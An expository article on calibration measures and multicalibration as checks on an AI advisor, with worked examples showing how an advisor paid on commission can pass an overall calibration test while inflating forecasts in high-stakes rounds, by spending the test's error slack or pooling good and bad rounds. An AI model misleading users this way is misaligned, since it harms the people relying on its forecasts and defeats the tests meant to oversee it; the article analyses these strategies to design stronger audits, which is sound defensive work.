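# Multicalibration and decision calibration as safeguards against manipulation in high-stakes rounds

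## Repeated advice, calibration and the error a test must allow

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. The idea goes back to the forecasting literature of the 1950s. Machine-learning researchers now use calibration to judge whether people can take a model's stated probabilities at face value.

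Suppose an AI system, the *advisor*, states a probability before each of many decisions, and a person or institution, the *user*, acts on it and bears the result. The user cannot see how the advisor makes its forecasts, but can record them and compare them with outcomes. Chance alone keeps the two from matching exactly, so the user must tolerate some error. An advisor with its own aims could place that error in the few decisions where the most is at stake.

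Three stricter requirements might prevent this. *Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be calibrated within each chosen group of rounds. *Decision calibration* requires them to be calibrated on the rounds where they lead to the same action. *Outcome indistinguishability* requires that no test from a chosen set can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random from the forecasts. All three build on plain calibration and on how a user turns forecasts into actions.

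### The repeated interaction

Each round $t$ begins when the stakes $s_t$ become known. The stakes multiply everything the user can win or lose in that round. The advisor then states a probability $p_t$ that the round will end in success, and the user picks an action. Finally, both sides see the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the record grows by one line.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies nearly the same interaction, between an expert who knows the true probabilities and a decision-maker who knows neither the process behind the outcomes nor the expert's strategy. The decision-maker relies only on the record. In a standard Bayesian model, the decision-maker would instead start with prior beliefs about the process and update them on every forecast, which Jain and Perchet consider a strong assumption even in simple settings.

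While the user trusts the forecasts, they play the *best response*, the action with the highest expected payoff if the forecast is true. With two actions, the best response usually depends on whether the forecast probability is above a threshold. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. That person should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) derives a similar threshold for a software engineer who can either pay a fee to hand a task to an AI coding agent or do it herself, which takes effort worth more than the fee. By its formula, if a finished task is worth 10, her effort is equivalent to a loss of 4 and the fee is 1, she should delegate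 when the agent's chance of success is above 0.7.

Their engineer, though, finds out how the agent would have done only when she delegates to it. An agent that expects to fail can therefore keep the failure off the record by reporting low confidence so that she turns it down. The model above makes the user's position easier than it often is in practice, because the user sees the outcome whatever she does, as with tomorrow's weather or the price of a share she decided not to buy.

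### Bias, calibration and expected calibration error

The *bias* of an advisor over a set of rounds $S$ is the average forecast minus the average outcome:

$$\text{bias}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}(p_t-y_t).$$

Positive bias means that the advisor was too optimistic. Calibration requires zero bias among the rounds that received the same forecast, for every forecast value. Write $n_v$ for the number of rounds with forecast $v$, and $\bar y_v$ for the share of them that ended in success; calibration then means $\bar y_v=v$ for every $v$ in use. The usual measure of how far an advisor falls short is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It averages the absolute bias at each forecast value, with weights equal to how often the advisor used that value:

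$$\text{ECE}=\sum_v \frac{n_v}{T}\,\bigl|v-\bar y_v\bigr|.$$

In an example from Jain and Perchet, it rains on five of ten days. One forecaster says 80% on five of the days, and it rains on four of them. On the other five days the forecast is 20%, and it rains once. This forecaster's ECE is zero. A bolder forecaster says 100% for the first group of days and 0% for the second. The bias is now +0.2 on the first group and −0.2 on the second, so the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2. The bolder forecaster's average bias over all ten days is zero because the two errors cancel. The ECE formula uses absolute values to prevent this cancellation.

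A third forecaster, who says 50% every day, also has an ECE of zero but is no use to anyone. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibeating Made Simple* that randomised procedures can achieve calibration without any knowledge of what produces the outcomes, so a good calibration record does not prove expertise.

Calibration justifies acting on the forecasts. If the advisor is calibrated, a fraction $v$ of the rounds with forecast $v$ ended in success, so the average payoff of any fixed action over those rounds is exactly what the user would have expected had the probability been $v$ each time. The best response to $v$ is then the best fixed action for those rounds. Gopalan and Hu state this as a theorem and add the converse, that the forecasts are perfectly calibrated if best responding to them is optimal for every possible decision task. The argument requires the payoffs to stay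 the same from round to round.

Small errors do limited damage under the same assumption. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hu and Wu (2024) show in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that a user who takes the forecasts at face value loses at most twice the ECE per round, compared with a user who replaces each forecast with the observed frequency. The loss can be much smaller. In one of their examples, the forecaster says 40% when the frequency of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but a user who takes an umbrella at 50% or more loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of the threshold as the observed frequency. The loss scales with the payoffs, so multiplying them by 100 makes the loss from the same miscalibration 100 times as large.

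ECE groups rounds only when their forecasts are exactly equal, so a tiny change in the forecasts can change it sharply. If half the days are wet and the forecaster always says 50%, the ECE is zero. If the forecaster instead says 50.1% on the wet days and 49.9% on the dry ones, the ECE jumps to 0.499, even though the forecasts have become more informative. In practice, people therefore often sort forecasts into bins, though Gopalan and Hu note that the result can then depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even. The problem does not arise when there are only a handful of forecast values.

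### Why a test needs a tolerance

Suppose the advisor is honest and the true probability is $v$ in each of $n$ rounds. The number of successes has variance $nv(1-v)$, so the share of successes typically misses $v$ by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{n}}.$$

At $v=0.5$ that is 0.05 after 100 rounds and 0.005 after 10,000. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so it never reaches zero on a finite record. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect for a truthful forecaster who says 50% on a long series of coin flips. Some records are too short to test at all. After a single day, a forecaster who gave an 80% chance of rain is off by 0.2 if it rained and 0.8 if it didn't, and so fails a test with a margin of 0.1 in either case.

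Chance errors also add up across forecast values, because ECE takes the absolute value of each error and so one cannot offset another. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) explains that the measured error is therefore positive even when the true error is zero. Simulations of perfectly calibrated models in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also show this upward bias. The bias grows as forecasts get finer. An honest advisor that spreads 10,000 rounds evenly over 100 values between 0 and 1 would show an ECE of roughly 0.03.

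Statisticians can subtract an estimate of the inflation, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* does. *V-ECE* (2026) instead proposes measuring the error on held-out data, which can understate it when the fitted correction is poor. Neither method removes the random scatter from one record to the next.

More data makes an exact calibration standard harder to meet. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that with a big enough sample, a significance test will inevitably reject the hypothesis of perfect calibration, because real data never match a theoretical distribution exactly. A user who required exact calibration would reject good advisors early on because of noise, and later because of imperfections too small to matter. The user therefore has to choose a *tolerance* $\varepsilon$, the largest ECE the test accepts.

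Multiplying the condition ECE ≤ $\varepsilon$ by the number of rounds $T$ gives

$$\sum_v\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}(p_t-y_t)\Bigr|\;\le\;\varepsilon T.$$

The right-hand side is the *calibration slack*, the total error an advisor can make without failing the test. With a tolerance of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the slack is 100. Leaving chance aside, an advisor could use all of it by overstating the probability by 0.01 in every round, by 0.1 in 1,000 rounds or by 0.5 in 200 rounds. The test does not restrict which rounds these are, and the inequality does not include the stakes $s_t$.

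Tightening the tolerance as the record grows helps less than it seems to. Jain and Perchet let the tolerance fall towards zero, but slowly enough that truthful forecasters don't keep failing. If it falls like $1/\sqrt T$, the same rate as the noise, then going from 10,000 rounds to a million lowers the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 but raises the slack (tolerance times rounds) from 100 to 1,000.

The error a test allows matters more because the theory of human-AI cooperation has started to assume calibration in place of rationality. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a human and a model who exchange predictions will usually reach agreement quickly if both meet certain calibration conditions. Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem instead assumed that both parties were fully Bayesian rational.

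### Testing an advisor and correcting one

An advisor's record has two uses for the user. The first is to test the advisor. In Jain and Perchet's model, the user recomputes the calibration error every period and plays the best response to the forecast as long as the error stays within a set margin. When the error exceeds the margin, the user ignores the forecasts and takes a default action until the record is good enough again. If the advisor is a financial analyst, the investor buys nothing and the analyst earns no commission. Jain and Perchet assume a large penalty for failing, because with a small one the advisor might do better by giving up on calibration. While the advisor passes, the user receives its forecasts unaltered, with whatever error the margin allows.

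The second use is correction by a *recalibration layer*, an algorithm run by the user or an auditor that revises the advisor's forecast before the outcome is known. The simplest version keeps a separate record of outcomes for each number the advisor uses. If success has followed a forecast of 0.4 only 20% of the time, the layer changes the next 0.4 to 0.2. *Calibeating* (2022) introduced the idea of improving on another forecaster in this way, using only the current forecast and the history. Chen and colleagues generalise it. They split the rounds by forecast value and run a fresh copy of a standard online-learning algorithm on each part.

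Correcting forecasts in this way does not guarantee that the corrected forecasts are calibrated. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) adds this guarantee with an algorithm that keeps the ECE of the corrected forecasts below a chosen level while making them at most slightly less accurate than the originals. The algorithm works even if the incoming forecasts and the outcomes depend on everything that has happened so far, so it covers an advisor that adapts to the layer.

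A calibration layer can correct an advisor's forecasts without threatening to penalize the advisor. An advisor that habitually reports 0.4 when the true probability is 0.2 does little harm once the layer has recorded enough outcomes to correct the error. But the layer uses only the current forecast and the past record, so it must treat two rounds alike if these are the same, even when the true probabilities differ.

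*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) states the condition precisely for a stylised model of two agents who pool information. A correction based on an agent's report and the previous agent's message recovers the agent's true belief, however overconfident or sycophantic the report, provided that different beliefs still lead to different reports. The paper also tests corrections on language models that were each shown part of a maze. Before correction, the models' stated probabilities often helped their partners no more than a proposed move alone. Correcting the probabilities improved performance across the models tested.

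### A numerical example

Consider a user who can buy contracts at a price of 0.4 each that pay 1 if some event happens. The stakes are the number of contracts on offer in a round. Approving the purchase pays

$$s_t\,(y_t-0.4),$$

and declining pays 0. The best response is to approve at any forecast of 0.4 or more, if the user approves in the case of a tie. There are 10,000 rounds of two kinds. The advisor knows the true probabilities; the user sees the stakes but not the probabilities.

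| | Routine rounds | High-stakes rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 9,900 | 100 |
| Stakes per round | 1 | 100 |
| True probability of success | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Expected payoff of approving, per round | +0.2 | −10 |
| Best response to an honest forecast | approve | decline |
| Expected total with honest advice | 1,980 | 0 |

With honest advice, the user earns an expected 1,980, all from the routine rounds. The right action in a high-stakes round is to stay out, which earns nothing. One mistaken approval there loses the user an expected 10, as much as 50 routine approvals earn.

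The user accepts an ECE of up to 0.01 over the whole record, which gives a slack of 100. This tolerance is not lax, since an honest advisor who says 0.6 and 0.3 as appropriate would have an average ECE of about 0.004 from chance alone. Under the normal approximation, the honest advisor's ECE would exceed 0.01 in about one record out of twenty. If the user halved the tolerance to 0.005, an honest advisor would fail about a third of the time.

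The 100 high-stakes rounds make up 1% of the rounds but carry about half of the stakes (10,000 of 19,900 units). When the advisor is honest, the forecasts in those rounds get 1% of the weight in the ECE.

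## How an advisor can pass an overall calibration test and still mislead when stakes are high

Suppose the advisor in the contract example earns a commission on every contract the user buys. It then gains from an approval even in the 100 high-stakes rounds, where the chance of success is only 0.3 and the user should decline. It can get those approvals by using some of the calibration slack, or by *pooling*, which means giving the same forecast to rounds with different true probabilities so that the errors cancel.

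### Spending the slack

The advisor's simplest plan is to forecast 0.5 in the 100 high-stakes rounds and tell the truth in the other 9,900. Each false forecast is 0.2 too high, so together they use 20 of the 100 units of slack. The ECE is 20/10,000 = 0.002, well below the tolerance of 0.01. The user approves in each high-stakes round because 0.5 is above the price of 0.4, and loses an expected 10 each time. These losses total 1,000 and cut the user's expected earnings from 1,980 to 980.

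These figures leave out chance errors. With those included, the dishonest advisor would exceed the tolerance in about one record in ten, compared with one in twenty for an honest advisor. The dishonest advisor can reduce that risk by lying less, since a forecast of 0.4 is enough for an approval and uses only 10 units of slack in total.

If each high-stakes round offered 1,000 contracts instead of 100, the user would lose 10,000, but the ECE would still be 0.002 because it ignores the stakes. If each offered more than 198, the user would do better to ignore the advisor and decline every contract.

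A tighter tolerance would stop this plan in principle. Even the smaller lie produces an ECE of 0.001, so any tolerance below that rules it out. But an honest advisor would fail a tolerance of 0.001 by chance about nine times out of ten. To cut that failure rate to one in twenty, the user would need about a million rounds with the same mix of stakes. If only 100 of those million rounds were high-stakes, the lie would again have far too little effect on the ECE to fail the test.

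An advisor who uses the slack also leaves evidence in the record. The advisor forecasts 0.5 in 100 rounds, and success follows in only about 30 of them. ECE makes this gap look small by averaging it with 9,900 honest rounds, but anyone who checks the 0.5 forecasts separately will notice it, because it is about four times the typical chance error. A recalibration layer would also detect the gap and start replacing 0.5 with about 0.3.

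### Pooling good rounds with bad ones

An advisor can remove the trace by forecasting 0.5 in 200 of the routine rounds too. The true probability there is 0.6, so these forecasts are 0.1 too low. Over the 300 rounds with a forecast of 0.5, the expected number of successes is

$$100\times 0.3+200\times 0.6=150,$$

exactly half. The forecast 0.5 is now calibrated, and so is the forecast 0.6 in the remaining 9,700 rounds. Chance aside, the ECE is zero. The 200 routine rounds cost the user nothing, because the best response is to approve at 0.5 just as it is at 0.6. The high-stakes rounds still lose 1,000.

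More generally, to hide $n$ bad rounds with true probability $q$ behind a forecast $v$, the advisor needs $k$ good rounds with true probability $r$, where

$$k\,(r-v)=n\,(v-q).$$

With a forecast of $v=0.4$, the lowest that gets an approval, the advisor can use 50 routine rounds to hide all 100 high-stakes ones. The advisor could also forecast 0.597, the overall success rate, in every round.

| Advisor's plan | High-stakes forecast | Routine forecast | ECE, chance aside | User's expected total |
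|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Spending slack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.002 | 980 |
| Pooling 300 rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 in 200 rounds, 0.6 in 9,700 | 0 | 980 |
| Pooling all rounds | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0 | 980 |

Even a very tight tolerance can't stop pooling, because pooling leaves no systematic error to detect. The advisor who pools 300 rounds would fail the 0.01 test about as often as an honest one. A recalibration layer that tracks outcomes by forecast value doesn't help either. Success follows a forecast of 0.5 half the time, so the layer leaves that forecast unchanged.

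### What an exact calibration test allows

Jain and Perchet prove that pooling is the only kind of misreporting that can pass their calibration test in the long run. They assume that the outcomes come from a stationary ergodic process, roughly one whose statistics do not drift and whose long-run frequencies settle at fixed values.

The penalty for each period in which the record fails the test must be more than $(1+\sqrt2)L$. Each action gives the expert a vector of payoffs, one for each outcome, and $L$ is the length of the longest such vector. With a smaller penalty, an expert might occasionally fail on purpose if this led to a more favourable mix of outcomes in the periods when the user listens. Jain and Perchet show that any such gain is at most proportional to the number of failures, so a high enough penalty per failure always outweighs it.

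The theorem describes the permitted forecasts as *mean-preserving contractions* of the truthful ones. A contraction merges some of the true probabilities and reports their average, which leaves the overall mean unchanged and makes the forecasts less spread out. Formally, let a share $\lambda_i$ of rounds have true probability $p_i$, and let the advisor give forecast $f_j$ in a fraction $G_{ij}$ of those rounds. If $\nu_j$ is the share of all rounds with forecast $f_j$, then

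$$\sum_i \lambda_i G_{ij}=\nu_j,\qquad \sum_i \lambda_i G_{ij}\,p_i=\nu_j f_j .$$

The first equation is a count of rounds. The second sets each forecast equal to the average true probability in the rounds where it is given. In the contract example, the truthful forecasts are 0.6 in 99% of rounds and 0.3 in 1%. After the advisor pools 300 rounds, the forecasts are 0.6 in 97% of rounds and 0.5 in 3%. The mean forecast is 0.597 in both cases.

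Jain and Perchet prove the result in both directions. Every calibrated strategy leads to a mean-preserving contraction, and for any contraction with finitely many forecast values, some calibrated strategy produces it and almost never fails the test. In one of their examples, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the site longer, while precise ones build its reputation. For suitable weights on these two aims, the best plan is to announce only 15% and 85%. The platform says 15% on eight out of nine days when the truth is 5%, and on one out of nine when it is 95%. The theorem also limits what the expert can do. The platform could not regularly announce 0% or 100% to look more precise, because any average of 5s and 95s lies between 5 and 95.

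The expert finds the most profitable contraction by solving a *Bayesian persuasion* problem, a model from a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. In that model, a sender commits in advance to a rule for turning what it learns into messages. The receiver, who knows the rule, uses the message to update their beliefs and then acts. Jain and Perchet show that the expert's highest long-run payoff equals the sender's payoff in a persuasion problem where the true probabilities are what the sender learns and the forecasts are the messages. Their expert cannot commit to a rule in advance, but the repeated test has the same effect as a commitment.

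However, payoffs in their game depend only on the outcome and the action, so the stakes are the same in every round. When stakes are unequal, the user in the contract example does worse than a Bayesian receiver would. A Bayesian who knew the advisor's rule would realise that the true probability is 0.3 whenever the advisor forecasts 0.5 on 100 contracts, and would decline.

A user might drop the calibration test and learn from experience which action has given the highest payoff after each forecast. Jain and Perchet find that this can be worse. In their example, the true probability is 20% or 80%, equally often, and the user learns from cumulative payoffs. For the first half of the game, the expert sends the signal "low" when the probability is 20% and "high" when it is 80%. Then it swaps the signals. The user's experience is now out of date, and for most of the second half the user takes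 actions that suit neither true probability. Under the example's payoffs, the user's action during that period yields an average of 3.8 when the probability is 80%, while the best action would have yielded 6.4. The expert averages about 2.55 per round over the whole game, compared with at most 2 against the calibration test.

### Fines for miscalibration and budgets for error

An advisor could face a penalty that grows with its calibration error, instead of a test that it passes or fails. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, study a platform that faces such a penalty. When the penalty is low, the platform makes more extreme claims and the customer responds less to them. When it is high, the platform can do as well as if it could commit to a forecasting rule in advance. Guo and Shmaya therefore treat the penalty for miscalibration as a measure of how far the platform can commit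 itself.

So even a very large fine leads to the persuasion outcome, which need not be truthful, because the fine applies only to miscalibration. In an earlier draft, *Costly Miscalibration in Communication* (2018), the sender pays when the stated probabilities differ from the true probabilities *given the message*. Given a pooled forecast of 0.5, the true probability of success is 0.5, so the advisor owes nothing.

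An advisor can also combine slack spending with pooling. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out the best forecasts for an advisor that has a fixed ECE budget and a user who takes every forecast at face value. When there are two actions and the advisor always wants approval, it starts with the rounds with the highest true probability and works downwards, giving each one the forecast that is just high enough to get approval. Rounds with a true probability above that forecast add to the room for error, which the rounds below it then use up. Once no room is left, the advisor forecasts truthfully in all remaining rounds.

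In the contract example, good rounds are so common that the advisor needs no budget, and under Feng and Tang's formula it forecasts 0.597 every time. The budget matters when good rounds are scarce. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds have a success probability of 0.6, and the other 9,000 have 0.3. Each good round is 0.2 above the threshold of 0.4 and each bad one is 0.1 below it, so the advisor can hide 2,000 bad rounds by pooling alone. A tolerance of 0.01 over 10,000 rounds allows another 100 units of error, enough to hide 1,000 more.

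Feng and Tang's general model lets the advisor's payoff vary between situations, as a commission does when it rises with the size of the purchase. One unit of slack covers ten bad rounds, in which the advisor can sell 1,000 contracts if each round offers 100, but only ten if each offers one. An advisor on commission would therefore use its slack on the high-stakes rounds first.

Feng and Tang construct a case in which a larger error budget helps the user over a certain range, because the advisor's best plan changes to one that happens to be more informative. But a user can hardly count on this without knowing what the advisor wants.

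Feng and Tang also find that when the advisor's payoff depends only on the user's action, there is an optimal plan whose forecasts are too high at the top of the range, too low at the bottom and accurate in the middle. They note that neural networks often make similar errors and suggest that their model may explain this. However, the pattern is weak evidence that an advisor is acting strategically, since networks trained with no such aim also show it.

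### Passing a test while knowing nothing

Statisticians and economists have long called calibration tests "manipulable", usually meaning that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass by randomising, not that an advisor can pass and still mislead when stakes are high. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can pass this way whatever outcomes occur. Roughly, the forecaster tracks past errors at each forecast value and randomises between neighbouring values whose errors point in opposite directions, so that neither outcome can make the errors grow for long.

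*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) explains why manipulable tests are a problem for anyone hiring an expert. Suppose a client pays for a forecast but imposes a penalty larger than the fee if the forecast fails a test, hoping that only informed experts will accept. If the test is manipulable, an uninformed expert can also accept, almost certain of passing.

Stricter versions of the test have the same weakness. Lehrer (2001) required average forecasts to match outcomes on several subsequences of rounds, and Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) studied further generalisations of calibration. Olszewski and Sandroni report that an ignorant forecaster can pass these tests and any other that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Checking calibration on extra subsets of rounds may still help against an informed advisor that pools rounds, because it can limit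 which rounds the advisor mixes.

Olszewski and Sandroni's own test avoids the problem by requiring the expert to hand over a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible history, including those that never happen. The tester fixes a list of outcome sequences and draws a neighbourhood around each, consisting of all sequences that begin the same way. The neighbourhoods are small enough that the expert's theory gives them very little probability. The tester rejects the theory if the actual outcomes keep landing in such neighbourhoods as these shrink, unless the outcomes are one of the listed sequences. A true theory passes with probability one. Any random method of making up theories is certain to fail on some sequences, and in a topological sense on most of them.

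This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a topologically large set of sequences can still be very unlikely. An ignorant expert can take any test that rarely rejects the truth, and any finite list of processes that might generate the data, and find a random method that will probably pass the test under every process on the list. An advisor that answers one question at a time also never provides a complete theory to test.

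An advisor can still manipulate the user when it knows little about individual rounds. Jain and Perchet show that an expert facing an unknown Markov chain (a process in which the next outcome depends only on the last few) can earn roughly what it would by always forecasting the long-run average. In the contract example that average is 0.597, and forecasting it every time gets every purchase approved, so an advisor that knew only the overall success rate could cause the user the same loss of 1,000. Knowing about individual rounds starts to help the advisor when bad rounds are common and it has to choose which ones to hide.

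### Measures that reward honest forecasts

So far the advisor has misreported to change what the user does. Haghtalab and colleagues ask whether a forecaster who cares only about low calibration error should tell the truth. They call a calibration measure *truthful* if honest forecasts nearly minimise its expected value.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is not truthful, meaning that a forecaster can sometimes lower it by misreporting. In one example, the outcomes come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, a certain failure and a certain success. The honest forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. After 300 blocks, the number of successes among the coin flips will typically be about seven away from 150, which gives an ECE of roughly 0.008. A strategic forecaster can reduce this to zero by forecasting 0.5 for one of the certain outcomes in each block. The forecaster picks the certain failure if the coin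 flip was a success, and the certain success if it was a failure, so the 0.5 forecasts in every block cover exactly one success and one failure.

Haghtalab and colleagues find similar gaps in nearly all the calibration measures they examine, and not only for contrived sequences. To fix this, they compute the error on a random subset of the rounds. A forecaster who doesn't know which past errors will count gains little by compensating for them, and honest forecasts then score within a constant factor of the best possible. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) identifies another motive for misreporting, which is to hedge against future uncertainty. This motive arises with U-calibration, which is based on the worst regret across all possible decision tasks.

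Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can be exactly truthful while also giving calibrated forecasts a low error and miscalibrated ones a high error. Their simplest case has $n$ fair coin flips followed by $n$ certain successes, and a measure that ignores the order of the rounds. In the rare event that every coin flip is a failure, an honest forecaster has made $n$ forecasts of 0.5 with no successes, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps forecasting 0.5 for the certain successes, the record looks perfectly calibrated. Lying only in that event therefore gives a lower expected error than always being honest.

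The proof gives a lower bound on the gain from lying, but this bound shrinks exponentially as the record grows. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures that are very close to truthful by subtracting an allowance for chance error from an ordinary calibration measure and then adding a small multiple of the squared error. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proposes a measure that is exactly truthful when forecasts cannot respond to earlier outcomes.

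A truthful measure removes the incentive to lie for a better score, but an advisor on commission can still profit from lying. Its error only has to be low enough to pass the test, not as low as possible. Pooled forecasts are calibrated, so any measure that gives calibrated forecasts a low error also gives pooled forecasts a low error.

Squared error does distinguish between them, because it also depends on how informative the forecasts are. It is also truthful, but Haghtalab and colleagues do not count it as a proper calibration measure, since even perfect forecasts of coin flips get a large penalty. In the contract example, pooling 300 rounds raises the average squared error by 0.0006, from 0.2397 to 0.2403, which is less than the typical chance variation of about 0.001 over 10,000 rounds. The user also cannot know that 0.2397 was achievable.

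### Error accounting and regret

On the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman makes a general objection to relying on calibration. Even randomised forecasts can be calibrated, so she distinguishes good individual decisions from calibration achieved through "clever posthoc error accounting". Pooling fits that description well, since the advisor offsets errors in high-stakes rounds with errors in low-stakes ones.

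Defenders of calibration can reply that the user still has no regret. The *regret* for a forecast is how much more the user would have earned by taking the best single action in every round with that forecast. The best response to a calibrated forecast is already that action, so the regret should be zero, and Jain and Perchet prove that it is zero in the long run in their game. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a general form of calibration is equivalent to having no regret of this kind.

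In the contract example, the reply holds if every round counts equally. If the user buys one contract in each of the 300 rounds with a pooled forecast of 0.5, half of the contracts succeed and approving earns 300 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 30. Declining earns nothing, so approving was the right choice.

With the actual stakes, the 200 routine rounds earn 40 and the 100 high-stakes rounds lose 1,000. Approving loses 960 in total, so the user regrets not having declined every time the forecast was 0.5. The proof fails because calibration makes the plain errors add up to zero, while the payoff depends on errors multiplied by stakes. If $n$ rounds share a calibrated forecast $v$, approving them earns

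$$\sum_t s_t\,(y_t-0.4)=n\bigl[\bar s\,(v-0.4)+\operatorname{Cov}(s,y)\bigr],$$

where $\bar s$ is their average stake and $\operatorname{Cov}(s,y)$ is the covariance between stakes and outcomes within the group. Here the average stake is 34 and the expected covariance is −6.6, which gives 300 × (3.4 − 6.6) = −960. The no-regret guarantee assumes that stakes and outcomes are uncorrelated among rounds with the same forecast, and the advisor controls which rounds those are.

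Weighting regret by the stakes exposes the advisor who pools 300 rounds, but not one who forecasts 0.597 every time. Approving everything earns 980 and declining everything earns nothing, so approval is the best single action even with the stakes included. The user's regret is therefore zero, although honest advice would have earned them 1,000 more. Regret misses this loss because it compares the user only with someone who takes the same action whenever the forecast is the same. Hullman notes that the usual case for acting on calibrated forecasts assumes a user with no information beyond the forecast. This user can also see how many contracts are on offer, and would have earned the full 1,980 by declining whenever there were 100 and approving otherwise.

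## Multicalibration: requiring calibration within high-stakes groups

The user in the contract example can check separately whether the forecasts are calibrated in the rounds with 100 contracts. Plain calibration does not guarantee that they are. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023) point out in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* that calibration holds only on average and can fail once a decision-maker considers other features they can see. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease-risk model that is calibrated over the general population but wrong for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall error much.

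*Multicalibration* requires calibration within each of many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to prevent discrimination. They worried, for example, that a lender's model might learn little about a disadvantaged community and give everyone in it the same low probability of repaying. If that probability matches the community's actual repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated within the community, but its creditworthy members still can't get loans. Multicalibration prevents this by also requiring calibration among the creditworthy members, as long as the lender's data can identify them.

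### The definition

Take a collection of groups, each of them a set of rounds $S$. The groups may overlap. Let $q_t$ be the true probability of success in round $t$, and let $S_v$ be the rounds in $S$ with forecast $v$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call the forecasts $\alpha$-calibrated on $S$ if

$$\Bigl|\frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{t\in S_v}(p_t-q_t)\Bigr|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every }v,$$

after setting aside at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the rounds in $S$. The forecasts are $\alpha$-multicalibrated if this is true of every group in the collection. The exemption is there because some forecast values occur too rarely within a group for anyone to estimate their bias. An auditor never sees the true probabilities, but in a large enough group, forecasts that meet the definition will very probably match the actual outcomes to within $2\alpha$.

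Later work replaces sets with weights. In *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), a group is a function $g(x,v)$ that gives each round a weight between 0 and 1. The weight can depend on the context $x$, meaning whatever is on record about the round before the forecast, and on the forecast $v$ itself. The error of group $g$ at forecast $v$ is

$$B(v,g)=\sum_{t:\,p_t=v} g(x_t,v)\,(v-y_t),$$

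and the multicalibration error is the largest value of $\sum_v |B(v,g)|$ over all groups $g$. An ordinary group has a weight of 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The more general form also covers groups such as "high-stakes rounds with a forecast of at least 0.4". Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra already used groups that depend on the forecast in 2003, under the name "forecast based checking rules".

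The weights can also be proportional to the stakes. If the stakes-weighted errors at forecast $v$ add up to zero, then approving every round with that forecast earns exactly

$$\sum_{t:\,p_t=v} s_t\,(y_t-0.4)=(v-0.4)\sum_{t:\,p_t=v} s_t .$$

So the best response to $v$ is again the best single action for those rounds, even when the stakes differ. Plain calibration guaranteed this only when stakes and outcomes were uncorrelated.

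### High-stakes rounds as a group

Suppose the user treats the 100 rounds with 100 contracts as a group. The table shows the results for the advisor's earlier plans and for a more careful plan that forecasts 0.41 in the high-stakes rounds and hides them among 58 routine rounds.

| Advisor's plan | Overall ECE, chance aside | Bias in the high-stakes group | User's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
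| Honest | 0 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Spending slack at 0.5 | 0.002 | +0.2 | 980 |
| Pooling 300 rounds at 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | 980 |
| Pooling all rounds at 0.597 | 0 | +0.297 | 980 |
| Pooling 158 rounds at 0.41 | 0 | +0.11 | 980 |

Pooling high-stakes rounds with routine ones no longer hides errors in the high-stakes rounds, because the routine rounds are outside the group and can't cancel them. Weighting by stakes also detects the plan that pools 300 rounds at 0.5. The 200 routine rounds total only 200 contracts, against 10,000 in the high-stakes rounds, so the weighted bias is still 0.194.

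How much the advisor can still lie depends on what the auditor divides the error by. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide the error at each forecast value by the number of rounds in the group that received that value. This stops a forecaster from spreading its errors over many rarely used values so that each error is too small to matter on its own. With a tolerance of 0.05, a forecast of 0.4 in the high-stakes group is not allowed, because its bias is 0.1. The advisor can lie only in the five exempt rounds, and the user loses 50 as a result.

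An auditor might instead average the errors over the group, as the ECE does. A tolerance of 0.05 then allows 5 units of error. That is enough to allow a forecast of 0.4 in 50 high-stakes rounds, in which case the user loses 500.

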